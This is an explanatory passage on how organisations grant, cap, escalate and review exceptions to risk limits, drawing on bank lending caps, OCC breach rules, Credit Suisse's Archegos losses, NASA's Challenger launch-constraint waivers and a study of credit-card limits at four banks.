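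The bank could wait for other borrowers to repay $5m, or sell some existing loans. It could also raise about $17m of new capital, which would lift the cap to roughly $155m (30% of $517m). The cheapest option may be to lend slightly less. If the building is worth $17m and the limit is 85%, the bank can lend $14.45m without an exception. The whole loan counts towards the cap, not just the part above the limit, so cutting the loan by $550,000 removes $15m from the total. A weakness of the cap is that a loan just over the limit counts as much as an equally large loan far above it.

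The caps shrink when the bank loses capital. A $50m loss would reduce its capital to $450m and its non-residential cap to $135m. The $140m it already held would then exceed the cap by $5m, even without new loans. The caps also depend on how the bank measures capital. The FDIC's *Real Estate Lending Standards* (2021) changed the calculation for FDIC-supervised banks because some smaller banks no longer had to calculate the original measure. The agency chose a method that would give roughly the same results as before, which avoided accidentally loosening the cap.

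The OCC's *Federal Regulators Advise Banks and Thrifts About Risks In High Loan-to-Value Residential* (1999) warned that supervisors would watch a bank more closely as its total approached the overall cap of 100% of capital. If a bank exceeds the cap, the OCC (1999) looks at its capital, its other risks and the quality of its controls before deciding whether to act. It may ask the bank to sell loans or raise capital.

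The cap limits the bank's combined exposure, through its exceptions, to a general fall in property prices, which a loan officer who judges one loan at a time has no reason to consider. A lender could fairly object that the bank would be rejecting the developer because of loans to other people. If the bank filled its $150m with mediocre exceptions in the spring, it may have to turn away a better one in the autumn. That possibility gives the bank a reason to be selective early in the year.

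A trading division could apply the same method to temporary limit increases. If it allowed a total of $5m in increases at once and other desks were already using $4m, the bond desk could get only $1m of the $2m it wanted. The division would have to choose between the desks or wait for an increase to expire.

### Listed exceptions and case-by-case requests

An airline can defer a listed repair as soon as it completes the paperwork and any maintenance task. The NRC estimates that a plant spends an average of 150 hours on the information for a request, and the decision involves a large group of regional and headquarters staff. A list is therefore much better for common, well-understood defects. The people who write it can also consider each defect when no flight is waiting to leave.

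Lists also make decisions more consistent. Two airlines with the same aircraft start from the same master list, whereas two nuclear plants with similar failures have to persuade people who may judge them differently. The NRC assigns someone to compare each request with earlier ones, but its chairman, Ho Nieh, has similarly criticized exemptions from its licensing rules. He called the exemptions "inefficient," "not predictable," and "not clear" when he presented an overhaul of those rules in July 2026, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

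A case-by-case request lets the approver look at the actual situation. The NRC's calculation covers all the equipment out of service at that plant on that day, and its staff also consider the weather forecast and the state of the power grid. A list is reliable only if each item on it has been properly evaluated. The FAA found that people had misapplied its process for equipment added to aircraft after their original certification, and nobody had evaluated some of that equipment for inclusion on a list. It issued a temporary policy in April 2018 to address the problem and later extended it until November 2019.

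The biggest danger with a listed exception is that it becomes routine. An airline that can always defer a repair for ten days has less reason to keep the spare part in stock, and may treat the tenth day as the normal time to make the repair. Having to request each exception individually discourages routine use because it takes effort, and it also draws attention to the failure. Airlines need the supervisory reviews and the threat of losing their right to extend deadlines partly because the list is easy to use.

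The NRC has had this difficulty with exceptions that cover a whole group of plants. In 2004 it stopped enforcing most fire-safety violations at plants that agreed to move to a new set of fire rules. Seven years later, the policy still covered 44 reactors, many of which relied on fire watches and other short-term measures. The NRC's then chairman, Gregory Jaczko, called this "unacceptable", according to ProPublica's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Chief Blasts Agency's Approach to Fire Safety*. The nuclear industry replied that citing companies for problems they were already fixing would be counterproductive, and the policy did exclude the most serious violations. But the fire watches made it easier for everyone to wait. The NRC still makes exceptions for whole classes of violation. *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum 2026-001* (Groom, 2026) contains one for certain problems with electrical circuit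 protection.

A bank could list a few familiar exceptions in advance and judge other requests case by case. The list might let a desk exceed its VaR limit by 10% for three days to buy a client's bonds, provided that the desk hedges them and the division has room under its cap. The bond desk would still have to make a case for exceeding its limit by 20% for ten days. The bank should give each entry on the list an expiry date, so that someone has to justify keeping it.

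## Escalating and reporting a breach

When a trading desk is above its limit without a valid exception, someone has to decide whether it must cut its positions or can have more time. An escalation rule sets in advance who decides and how quickly.

Suppose the bond desk's ten-day increase has expired and its VaR is still $12m against the usual $10m. The escalation rule needs a trigger, which can be the size of a breach, its length or the number of breaches. It might cover any excess of more than 10% of the limit, any excess that lasts more than two days, and any third breach within three months. A desk could avoid a trigger based only on size by staying 5% over its limit all year, or one based only on length by dipping under the limit every Friday to go over again on Monday.

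The rule also needs a deadline and a named recipient who has the power to make the desk sell. If the recipient is a committee, any response to the breach has to wait for the next meeting, and no single member is accountable for it. The deadline should run from the day the breach began and shouldn't restart when the recipient asks for more information. By the deadline, the head of the desk should have supplied a written plan listing the bonds she will sell, the dates, and the VaR she expects on each date, so the risk officer can tell within days whether the plan is working.

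Finally, the rule needs a default action in case the deadline passes without a decision. Otherwise the desk can keep its position until someone acts. A sensible first default is to ban trades that would increase the exposure, because a ban costs little and is easy to reverse. If there is still no decision a week later, the desk might have to sell enough bonds to get back to $10m. The recipient can override either default, but only in writing.

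### The OCC's breach provisions

The OCC's guidelines for large American banks contain a section on limit breaches with five requirements:

1. The bank must identify breaches of its risk appetite statement, its limits on concentrations of risk and its front-line units' own limits. The bond desk's $2m excess therefore counts even if the trading division is within its total.
2. It must distinguish breaches by how severely they affect the bank. A 20% excess on one desk may matter less than a 2% excess on a limit for the whole bank.
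3. It must have protocols for when and how to inform the board, the front-line unit's managers, the risk function, internal audit and the OCC, depending on severity.
4. Those protocols must require a written description of how the bank will resolve the breach, or how it did. A desk that is already back under its limit still has to explain itself.
5. It must hold people accountable for reporting and resolving breaches, with consequences that reflect how large and frequent the breaches are and whether they recur.

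A separate passage on pay supports the fifth requirement. When a bank sets pay in its front-line units, it should consider how promptly they fix problems that the risk function or internal audit has raised.

The guidelines don't set a number of days or a default action for escalation, leaving both to the bank. A bank could arguably comply while reporting the same breach to all the required people every month for a year.

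The bank also has to decide how soon to tell each recipient about a breach. The risk function must report to the board or its risk committee on concentration limits at least quarterly, but the board should hear within a day or two about a breach of a limit it set, because only the board can allow that breach to continue. It should hear about a desk's breach if executives have missed the deadline for resolving it, or if the chief executive is not making the desk comply.

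Internal audit can usually wait for a monthly list, but it should hear about a missed deadline or a concealed breach immediately. Under the guidelines, the auditors must then tell the board's audit committee about significant cases in which the front line or the risk function ignored the bank's framework.

A bank should tell its supervisor at once about a breach of a legal requirement, and soon after about any breach that could seriously harm the bank or that managers can't fix. A notice achieves little if nobody follows it up, as happened with JPMorgan's notices to the OCC about the London Whale. American examiners may pay less attention to escalation procedures once the narrower rule on formal criticism takes effect in November 2026. But according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision, MRAs, And Enforcement Framework* (2026), examiners can act on a smaller potential harm at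 a riskier or more complex bank, so a large trading bank with weak escalation could still face criticism.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management was the family office of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. A family office is a firm that invests one family's money. When Archegos defaulted in March 2021, the Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5bn. The fullest account is Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a committee of the bank's board after more than 80 interviews. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the British bank regulator, fined two Credit Suisse subsidiaries, and its *Final Notice* (2023) adds details about approvals in London.

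Archegos came to trade mainly through total return swaps. Under these contracts, Credit Suisse paid Archegos any rise in a share's price, and Archegos paid the bank any fall, plus interest. The bank usually bought the shares too, so that its gains or losses on them offset those on the swap. It would lose money only if prices fell and Archegos couldn't pay. To protect itself, the bank required a deposit called initial margin.

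In 2019 Credit Suisse cut this deposit from an average of 20% of a swap's value to 7.5%. Archegos had said that another bank charged less, and Archegos's bets on falling prices then roughly offset its bets on rising ones. The deposit was fixed in dollars, so if a share rose from $100 to $150, a $7.50 deposit shrank to 5% of the position. Early in 2020 Archegos moved heavily towards bets on rising prices, which removed the reason for the low deposit, but the bank didn't raise the deposit.

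#### The two limits

Credit Risk Management, a second-line team, set two limits on the bank's exposure to Archegos.

| Measure | What it estimated | Limit in 2020 | Level in summer 2020 | Time over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential exposure | The most that the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, after counting its margin and leaving out the worst 5% of cases | $20m | $528m on 24 August | 169 days on the bank's list of breaches, until early March 2021 |
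| Scenario exposure | The loss, after margin, if shares fell by 30% in developed markets and 45% in Japan and emerging markets | $250m | $828m on 22 July | Almost every week from mid-July 2020 until the default |

In August, potential exposure to Archegos was more than 26 times its limit. The scenario figure assumed that all shares in a market fell together, so it dropped when Archegos bet against whole stock indices at the bank's request. But Archegos had concentrated its money in a few companies, and these bets gave little protection if those companies fell on their own.

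#### A limit that staff stopped believing

Credit Suisse changed its model for potential exposure in January 2020, and the figures for many clients jumped. Staff found that bad data and calculation errors had caused some of the increases. After that, they tended to check high figures at length or dismiss them. Traders didn't check potential exposure before they traded, and left that to the risk staff.

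The doubts had some basis. On 5 March 2021, three weeks before the default, the model put potential exposure to Archegos at only about $220,000. But in February the bank's retired model had shown $195m, almost four times the limit, which the bank had by then raised to $50m. The scenario figures had also shown a large breach since July.

The bank kept the limit in force while the people responsible for it discounted the measurements. If a measure is unreliable, it would be safer to suspend the limit openly, replace it with a simpler one (such as a cap on the total value of a client's swaps), and set a date for repairing the model.

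#### Reports without a decision

A first-line unit called Prime Services Risk set clients' margins and was supposed to keep clients within their limits. Its head reported to the business whose risks he monitored. After the previous head died in February 2020, the bank appointed a successor who had never held a risk job. He had spent 13 years in sales and marketing on the swaps desk and had dealt with Archegos as a client for several years.

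The bank required its investment bank's chief risk officer to sign off on any scenario breach above $125m, and its global chief credit officer to sign off on any above $1bn. The analyst who covered the client also had to explain each breach and provide a plan. But the bank's internal auditors found in October 2020 that it had no set timelines for resolving breaches.

On 22 July the credit-risk analyst covering Archegos asked the first-line unit how it would bring the exposure down. The unit suggested charging more margin as the portfolio became more one-sided. Credit Risk Management replied on 10 August that this was sensible, and the unit doesn't seem to have answered. On 25 August Credit Risk Management insisted that Archegos add no more bets on rising prices at the existing margin. Two weeks later, traders renewed six such bets, held as swaps, for two years at a 7.5% margin.

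In September, the analyst told his supervisor that a salesperson still learning the job was running the unit. They agreed that the unit was not doing enough, but when they pressed it again, they accepted an assurance that it was making progress. Meanwhile, the two teams had agreed to calculate the Archegos exposure using a milder crash scenario, with falls of 20% and 30%. As in the London Whale case, this reduced the reported exposure without any sale of positions, though here the exposure was still nearly twice the limit.

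Everyone in these email exchanges knew about the breach. The senders asked whether the unit was comfortable or had made progress, but neither question required anyone to choose between more margin and a smaller portfolio.

#### A committee that deferred

Credit Suisse had lost $214m in March 2020 when another hedge fund, Malachite, collapsed. The warnings before the collapse had included breaches of Malachite's potential-exposure limit. In response to the loss, the bank created a Counterparty Oversight Committee to review clients whose risk was large compared with the revenue they brought in. The investment bank's chief risk officer and chief operating officer chaired the committee. Its members included the head of the equities business but not the two executives who ran Prime Services, the business that dealt with Archegos.

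The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, on 29 September 2020. The committee's papers showed potential exposure of $395m and scenario exposure of $921m. The head of the first-line unit said that his unit and Credit Risk Management had already agreed on four actions: new trades would need more margin; Archegos had moved $500m of hard-to-sell shares elsewhere; the bank would discuss extra margin for one-sided portfolios; and the swaps would move to a British subsidiary with a higher risk appetite. Moving the swaps would give Archegos a higher limit without making its portfolio safer.

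The committee told Credit Risk Management to report any changes and said that it would return to Archegos "at a future meeting", but it didn't discuss Archegos again for more than five months. It also asked for a comparison between Archegos's margin and the bank's standard terms. Nobody produced one, and one member told the investigators that the committee had no "teeth".

A committee may have good reason to put off a decision, and this one heard that Archegos had met every margin call during the market turmoil of early 2020. But it could have set a date for the next discussion and stopped the exposure from growing until then.

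#### Deadlines without consequences

The British subsidiary that first held the swaps had a separate limit of $400m, based on a related crash scenario. Exposure reached $799m in late September. Unless the bank fixed this before 6 October, the breach would go to the subsidiary's risk management committee. On 2 October Credit Risk Management asked for a temporary increase to $900m, and senior risk managers approved it.

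The Prudential Regulation Authority found that they approved the increase on the day they received the request, and that staff in London had listed its drawbacks but not passed them on. The new limit was only $100m below the subsidiary's limit for top-rated clearing houses and important governments. On 30 November Credit Risk Management asked to extend the increase to the end of December, and senior risk managers agreed the next morning, again without conditions. Later in December the bank moved the swaps to the other subsidiary, where they immediately exceeded an $800m limit.

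Early in 2021 Credit Risk Management downgraded Archegos's credit rating but raised its potential-exposure limit from $20m to $50m, even though the bank's guidance for clients with the new rating was a maximum of $10m. Credit Risk Management also doubled the scenario limit from $250m to $500m. Scenario exposure was about $1.4bn under the original, harsher test, so the higher limit reduced the excess from $1.15bn to $0.9bn. The global chief credit officer had to sign off breaches that reached $1bn. If the bank measured a breach by the excess, the higher limit took this one back below that level, whether or not anyone intended it to.

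In February Credit Risk Management said that Archegos should post about $1bn more margin. The head of the first-line unit objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Credit Suisse asked for $750m and got $500m, mostly from money that Archegos already had on deposit at the bank and could otherwise have withdrawn. Credit Suisse had a contractual right to demand more at three days' notice, but according to its report, the business saw using it as a "nuclear" option.

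A software team had calculated that Archegos would have to deposit another $3bn if its swaps came under the rules for its ordinary share-trading account, which required a larger deposit as risk rose. The head of the first-line unit asked for easier terms, which came to about $1.3bn. He doesn't seem to have told Credit Risk Management about the $3bn figure. The bank sent Archegos the easier terms on 24 February, but Archegos put off replying and cancelled three calls about them in the five business days before it defaulted.

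When the oversight committee met again on 8 March, it had six clients to discuss in 90 minutes. It learned that Archegos's positions totalled $20bn, against $5bn for the next-largest client of the swaps business. This time it set a deadline of a couple of weeks for Archegos to move to the new terms. If there was no progress by the middle of the week of 15 March, the bank would do no more than request $250m, about a fifth of what even the gentler terms required.

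Archegos never moved to the new terms. Between 11 and 19 March the bank paid it $2.4bn, mostly gains on the swaps that Archegos was entitled to collect. The bank might have kept some or all of this money if it had first used its right to raise the deposit. On 12 March traders renewed $13bn of swaps by mistake, although the first-line unit had told them not to. This made little difference to the loss, because the old swaps would have run until after the default. But the mistake suggests that a bank should build a trading freeze into its systems rather than rely on an instruction to traders.

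#### Why senior executives did not know

The two heads of Prime Services each believed that someone else was responsible for Archegos. The one in New York said he didn't supervise swaps, and the one in London said his colleague in New York ran all the American business. From November 2019 until the default, both received a weekly update that included Archegos, but neither claimed to know much about the client. A risk committee they sat on stopped meeting in 2020.

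The investment bank's chief risk officer and the head of equities knew about the breaches, but the investigators found no evidence that either of them escalated the matter. Under the bank's escalation levels, a scenario breach between $125m and $1bn did not have to go above the chief risk officer, even if it had lasted for months.

The chief executive of Credit Suisse's investment bank and the group's chief risk officer recalled first hearing of Archegos on the evening of 24 March 2021. The main shares it had invested in were falling, and it had just told the bank that it couldn't meet the next day's demands for money. Credit Suisse declared it in default on 26 March. The bank lost $5.5bn, more than half of the roughly $10bn that all of Archegos's banks lost. It had earned about $16m from the client in 2020.

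#### The bank's response

Credit Suisse's report considers it likely that Archegos deceived the bank about the size of its positions elsewhere. In February, for instance, Archegos said it had $6.6bn in cash and spare margin, which reassured the credit-risk team. The head of the first-line unit said the oversight committee had approved his gradual approach. But the investigators concluded that staff already had enough information to act. They found no fraud or ill intent at the bank and blamed failures of management and risk culture.

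After the default, the bank imposed strict time limits for fixing breaches, capped its exposure to each client and set minimum margins. It dismissed several people and fined others. In 90 days it also moved 195 clients to margins that adjust with risk. It had moved only four in the previous six months, largely because the bank had not made the move a priority.

The Prudential Regulation Authority fined the British subsidiaries £87m in July 2023, after a discount for settling early. It also recorded that one of them had fallen below its legal minimum of liquid assets at the end of March 2021. The bank discovered the shortfall only in mid-April.

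### Too many escalations

A bank can also escalate too much. In October 2020 Credit Suisse's internal auditors counted 1,004 open breaches of limits on its exposure to trading clients. New trades or changes in collateral had caused 180 of them, which had been open for an average of 47 days. Market movements had caused the other 824, which had been open for an average of 100 days. Spending 15 minutes on each breach would take a senior manager more than six working weeks. Managers told the investigators that they received too many reports to absorb.

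The OCC's second requirement calls for severity grades, which let a bank send most breaches to junior staff. A minor breach might appear only on the desk risk officer's list. A serious one might go to the chief risk officer with a plan, and a severe one might require a phone call and a decision the same day. If only ten of the 1,004 breaches were severe, a senior manager could spend an hour on each.

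The grade should depend on both the percentage and the amount by which the exposure exceeds the limit. A client with a $1m limit and an exposure of $26m is as far over in percentage terms as Archegos was in August 2020, but the bank stands to lose much less. The grade should also rise automatically with age, so that a moderate breach can't stay with the same person for months. A breach shouldn't get a lower grade just because the market caused it, since rising share prices did much to erode Archegos's margin. The cause is more useful for choosing the remedy than for setting the grade.

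Grading would not have been enough at Credit Suisse, because the weekly update that included Archegos already listed only four to six clients. A client starts to look normal after 16 months on such a list. Each entry should state what decision the recipient must make and by when, and if a client appears for a second month, the case should go to someone more senior.

### A timetable for Archegos

This illustrative timetable starts on 15 July 2020, when Archegos's scenario exposure was $604m, 142% over its $250m limit. A breach of that size counts as severe in this timetable.

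| Time since the breach | Date | What the rule would require | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 15 July 2020 | Traders stop adding to Archegos's bets on rising prices, and the investment bank's chief risk officer receives the breach | Archegos was still adding to them in August |
| One week | 22 July | The first-line unit submits a written plan with dates | Exposure was $828m, and the unit suggested a new margin scheme by email |
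| Two weeks | 29 July | The chief risk officer decides. If he doesn't, the bank gives three days' notice of higher margin | The suggestion was waiting for a reply |
| Four weeks | 12 August | If the breach continues, it goes to the investment bank's chief executive, the group's chief risk officer and internal audit, and the bank begins to end swaps | Exposure was $847m, and the two executives would not recall hearing of Archegos until March 2021 |
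| Eight weeks | 9 September | The board's risk committee and the supervisor hear of the breach | Traders renewed six swaps at 7.5% |

Each extra dollar of margin reduces scenario exposure by a dollar. On the figures for 22 July, Credit Suisse would have had to ask for $578m to cut the exposure from $828m to $250m. Archegos could probably have paid, since by early October it had about $4.1bn of net assets, 40% of it in cash. But it might have moved to another bank, and Credit Suisse would have lost a client worth about $16m a year.

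An extra $578m would have covered only about a tenth of the eventual loss. The freeze on new positions would probably have mattered more, because Archegos's portfolio at the bank more than doubled between September and March. Rising share prices caused part of that growth, so the bank would have had to reapply the timetable whenever exposure went back over the limit.

In February 2021, two of the bank's analysts noticed that strict enforcement could be dangerous. Archegos held much the same shares through several other banks, and might have to sell everything if they all demanded more margin at once. By then, Archegos estimated that selling its whole portfolio would take between two weeks and a month, up from a few days in earlier years. The bank could therefore have enforced the limit more safely when the breach began.

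## When exceptions are repeated

An approver who judges each request separately can make a sensible decision every time and still let the organisation take too much risk. Suppose that every exception carries a 1% chance of a severe loss, and that the expected gain makes this worth accepting. If the organisation grants twenty of them, the chance of at least one severe loss is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^20 ≈ 18%

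After 69 exceptions it reaches 50%.

Twenty bets that are each worthwhile are still worthwhile together if the bank can absorb many losses. The total risk matters when a single loss could ruin the bank or kill people, because later gains can't make up for it. A board might accept a 5% chance of such a loss in a year. If each exception carries a 1% risk, the sixth would take the bank past that limit, but whoever approved it would see only another 1%.

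The 18% figure assumes that the exceptions are independent, meaning that a loss on one doesn't make a loss on the others more likely. If all twenty depend on the same thing, such as steady bond prices, the chance of any loss could be as low as 1%, but a loss on one would mean a loss on all twenty at once. A cap on total exceptions helps limit that combined loss, while counting repeats helps with the danger that builds up when an organisation takes the same small risk again and again.

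### What a run of successes proves

People who have granted an exception several times without trouble tend to feel surer that it is safe. They have some reason to, but less than most people would guess. Suppose that an organisation has waived a requirement six times and nothing has gone wrong. To find which failure rates this rules out at 95% confidence, we look for the rate at which six successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

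(1 − p)^6 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%

Six uneventful waivers therefore rule out only failure rates above about 39%. If the true rate were 10%, the organisation would still get through six waivers without a failure 53% of the time.

| Uneventful exceptions in a row | Failure rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 | Above 39% |
| 24 | Above 12% |
| 59 | Above 5% |
| 299 | Above 1% |

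This calculation assumes that the chance of failure is the same each time, that the outcomes are independent, and that someone would notice a failure. It applies to the next exception only if the conditions are similar. The 39% isn't an estimate of the risk. Engineers may have tests or calculations that justify a much lower figure, but six successes add little to that evidence.

A successful exception can also contain a warning. If a trading desk exceeds its limit six times and makes money each time, but twice comes within a day of being unable to sell, the near misses are more informative than the profits. NASA had warnings of this kind before it lost the space shuttle Challenger.

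### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, traced how NASA had come to accept damage to the seals in the boosters' joints.

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup, and putty kept the heat away from them. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to reach the rings. But in a 1977 test the joints bent open under pressure instead of closing as the designers had expected, and later tests showed that this could leave the second ring unable to seal. In December 1982 NASA officially stopped counting the second ring as a backup. Its rules required such systems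 to survive a single failure, so managers signed a document to waive that requirement the following March, about a week before the next launch. Many of them still assumed that the second ring would nearly always work.

Meanwhile, the damage got worse:

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas eroded 0.053 inches of a first ring | Nobody raised it in the readiness review for the next flight |
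| February 1984 | Gas eroded first rings in two joints | Engineers calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | Gas got past first rings on the coldest launch so far | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas eroded the second ring | NASA imposed a launch constraint |

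The April 1985 erosion was almost twice the calculated maximum. The calculation had assumed that the first ring would seal, and this one hadn't.

#### The constraint and its waivers

The damaged ring was in a nozzle joint, near the rear of the booster. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed the launch constraint together with a committee there. Under Marshall's written definition, a constraint lasted until engineers had resolved the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the flight in question. Mulloy waived the constraint for the next six flights. He could do this himself because he had, in his words, "ultimate responsibility" for the boosters' readiness. This was self-approval, since he was waiving a limit he had helped set on his own project.

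Mulloy did have a technical reason. Before each launch, technicians tested the joints by pumping air between the rings. At low pressure, putty could hold the air in even if the first ring was faulty, which would explain why nobody had noticed the bad ring in April. Marshall raised the pressure so that the air would blow through the putty and test the ring itself. But the air left holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the ring during launch. As Marshall raised the test pressure in two steps, the share of flights with damage at the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. The compensating control made the first ring more likely to seal, but also more likely to be damaged by gas.

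The shuttle came back after each waiver, but the Commission's flight records show heat effects or erosion on nozzle rings after five of the six flights.

Challenger failed at a joint between two segments, a kind of joint the constraint didn't cover. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he hadn't put a constraint on these joints at the same time. He replied that damage to a second ring was new, whereas the first rings had always sealed until then despite some erosion. She suggested that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the other joints too. Mulloy blamed the nozzle damage on the weaker leak test and said that the joints between segments were already getting the stronger one. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his managers in July 1985 that if a joint between segments were damaged in the same way, it would be a "jump ball"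 whether it held. Enforcing the constraint would therefore have saved Challenger only if NASA had grounded the shuttle long enough to fix both kinds of joint.

#### Who did not know

According to the Commission, three of the senior officials reviewing Challenger's readiness did not know about the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers. They were Jesse Moore, who ran space flight at NASA headquarters, Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and James Thomas, a senior launch official at the Kennedy Space Center. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme level, where Aldrich worked, but the investigators found no mention of this one in the briefing documents for any readiness review. Thiokol's witnesses said they hadn't known about it either, though the company's letters cited the number of the problem report that contained it.

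In August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol managers presented every known case of the damage to NASA headquarters and recommended that flights continue while they worked on a repair. The investigators concluded that the information in this briefing was enough to require a repair before the next flight. But nobody had asked headquarters to approve or refuse a waiver, so officials there could hear about the problem without having to decide whether the next shuttle should fly.

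In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although the repair was unfinished. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, recalled that Marshall's director of engineering wanted to clear problems that had been open for six months or more. Asked why he had proposed closing this one, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he rejected the proposal, but staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. He said he had waived the constraint for Challenger too, but no record of that waiver exists.

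The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold could stop the rings from sealing. Managers looked at the temperatures of only the flights that had suffered damage, and saw no pattern because some had been warm and some cold. The Commission looked at all 24 flights and found seal damage on three of the 20 with joints at 66°F or warmer and on all four of the colder ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been only about 1 in 300. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, so the 24 safe returns were little evidence that this launch would be safe.

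### Normalisation of deviance

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, called NASA's decisions "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe flight became a reason to lower the standard for the next. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident with a similar view, expecting to find managers who had broken rules to meet the schedule. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) explains how NASA's records changed her mind.

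She found that several actions that looked like violations had followed NASA's procedures. A launch constraint required an extra review before a flight, and a waiver was a signed record that engineers had done the review and that an exception was allowed. Members of the Commission had taken "waive" to mean "ignore". The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, also appeared on the charts for other shuttle parts, because NASA required engineers to judge the remaining risk in each part before a launch.

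Vaughan called the process she found "the normalisation of deviance". After a flight, engineers would find unexpected damage and treat it as a possible sign of danger. They would analyse it, conclude that the joint still had some margin, and classify the damage as an acceptable risk. When the next flight returned safely, that decision became a precedent. Somewhat worse damage then seemed a small step from what they had already accepted, although the original design allowed none. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, with popularising the term. Vaughan later described how NASA had repeatedly accepted foam strikes before it lost the shuttle Columbia.

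She gives three causes. The first is that the repeated decisions themselves created a shared belief that the joints were safe. The second is pressure from outside the team. Congress and the White House had cut NASA's budget and judged the shuttle by its efficiency, so engineers as well as managers thought it normal to balance safety against cost and schedule. The third is structural secrecy, her term for how NASA's organisation hid the seriousness of the problem even when nobody meant to hide it. Engineers at the lowest level argued for whole days over thick packages of charts, but by the time the analysis reached the top review, it had been cut to two pages and ten minutes and no longer included their doubts.

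Unlike a story about reckless managers, her account explains why the engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had produced many of the earlier analyses that supported flying. Fifteen working engineers took part in the discussion on the eve of the launch, but the Commission called only the seven who had opposed launching to testify. This made the split between cautious engineers and reckless managers look clearer than it was.

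The main criticism of Vaughan's account is that people can follow the rules and still behave badly. Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds the book mostly persuasive, but says its case against misconduct as an explanation too often relies on showing that people followed procedure, which "tends to assume what needs to be proven". A manager who privately doubted the seals could have used a correctly signed waiver as cover. Meiksins also notes that Vaughan had limited access to events at Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than the records suggest. Boisjoly, who had argued against the launch, had a different objection. After reading Vaughan's draft, he told her, "You make us sound like puppets." Her explanation seemed to leave no room for anyone to have chosen differently.

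The written definition of a launch constraint gives the critics some support, because Marshall was supposed to have reason to think that the problem would not occur on the next flight. If the problem was erosion of the nozzle rings, it kept recurring, and the later waivers are hard to defend. Mulloy could argue that the new leak test had dealt with the problem if it was only the failure of a first ring followed by erosion of the second. He told the Commission that he checked whether the damage stayed within NASA's experience. That test is weaker than the definition, and it gets easier to pass as the damage gets worse, because each new case becomes part of that experience.

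An organisation can draw the same lesson from either account. The waivers already had a signature and a technical argument, so another form would have made little difference. The process lacked a decision by someone outside the booster project, who would compare the damage with the original requirement instead of with the last flight.

### Credit-card limits at four banks

Challenger is one case, and people study it because it ended in disaster. The study of credit-card limits by Eder and colleagues describes more ordinary behaviour by organisations that keep reaching a limit. It concentrates on 79 measures related to the balances customers owed.

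The researchers describe breaches as rare, but their summary statistics show measures above the red limit in 7.1% of monthly observations before April 2020 and 9.6% afterwards. These figures may be high partly because a breach lasting six months counts six times, and breaches tended to last. A measure over its limit one month was 54 percentage points more likely to be over it the next month than a measure using less than 70% of its limit.

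The banks changed about 5% of limits in an ordinary month and about 12% in the month after a breach. The direction of the changes is more revealing. These approximate monthly rates come from adding up the study's regression estimates:

| Share of the limit in use the month before | Bank loosened the limit | Bank tightened the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 70–80% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
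| 80–90% | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| 90–100% | 7.9% | 5.7% |
| Over 100% | 7.6% | 4.7% |

One reading is that the banks loosened limits under pressure. When they were using less than 90% of a limit, they tightened it slightly more often than they loosened it. Above 90%, where a limit starts to get in the way of business, they loosened it more often. They were about as likely to loosen a limit that was about to be breached as one that had just been breached, and loosening it beforehand avoids a breach that someone would have to explain.

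The banks may instead have been correcting limits that no longer suited their portfolios. Staff have little reason to review a limit when the portfolio is far below it. As use rises, they look at the limit more closely and sometimes find it too loose, which would explain why tightening also became more common. The business line also needed the risk function's agreement to any change.

Both probably happened. We can't separate them because the study doesn't report the reasons the banks gave or whether more customers defaulted after a bank loosened a limit. It also can't distinguish a temporary increase from a permanent one.

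Eder and colleagues infer that most breaches led the banks to reduce risk, partly because most limits stayed the same after a breach. They don't count how many did. A bank can also keep a limit without reducing its exposure, as JPMorgan did with its $5m limit on sensitivity to credit premiums. Since so many breaches continued into the next month, the same may have happened with some of the unchanged limits, although card balances also take time to fall.

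### The exception register

An organisation can't notice a pattern in its exceptions if the approvals are in different people's inboxes. It needs an exception register, which records every exception with its reason, approver, conditions, expiry and outcome. Here is part of an invented register for the bond desk, which has a VaR limit of $10m:

| Approved | VaR allowed | Reason | Approver | Expiry | Back under $10m | Outcome |
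|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | $11m | Client selling bonds | Desk's risk officer | 22 January | 20 January | $0.2m gain |
| 9 March | $12m | Client selling bonds | Chief risk officer | 19 March | 19 March | $0.3m gain, but one buyer withdrew |
| 18 May | $12m | Client selling bonds | Board's risk committee | 28 May | 5 June | $0.4m loss |

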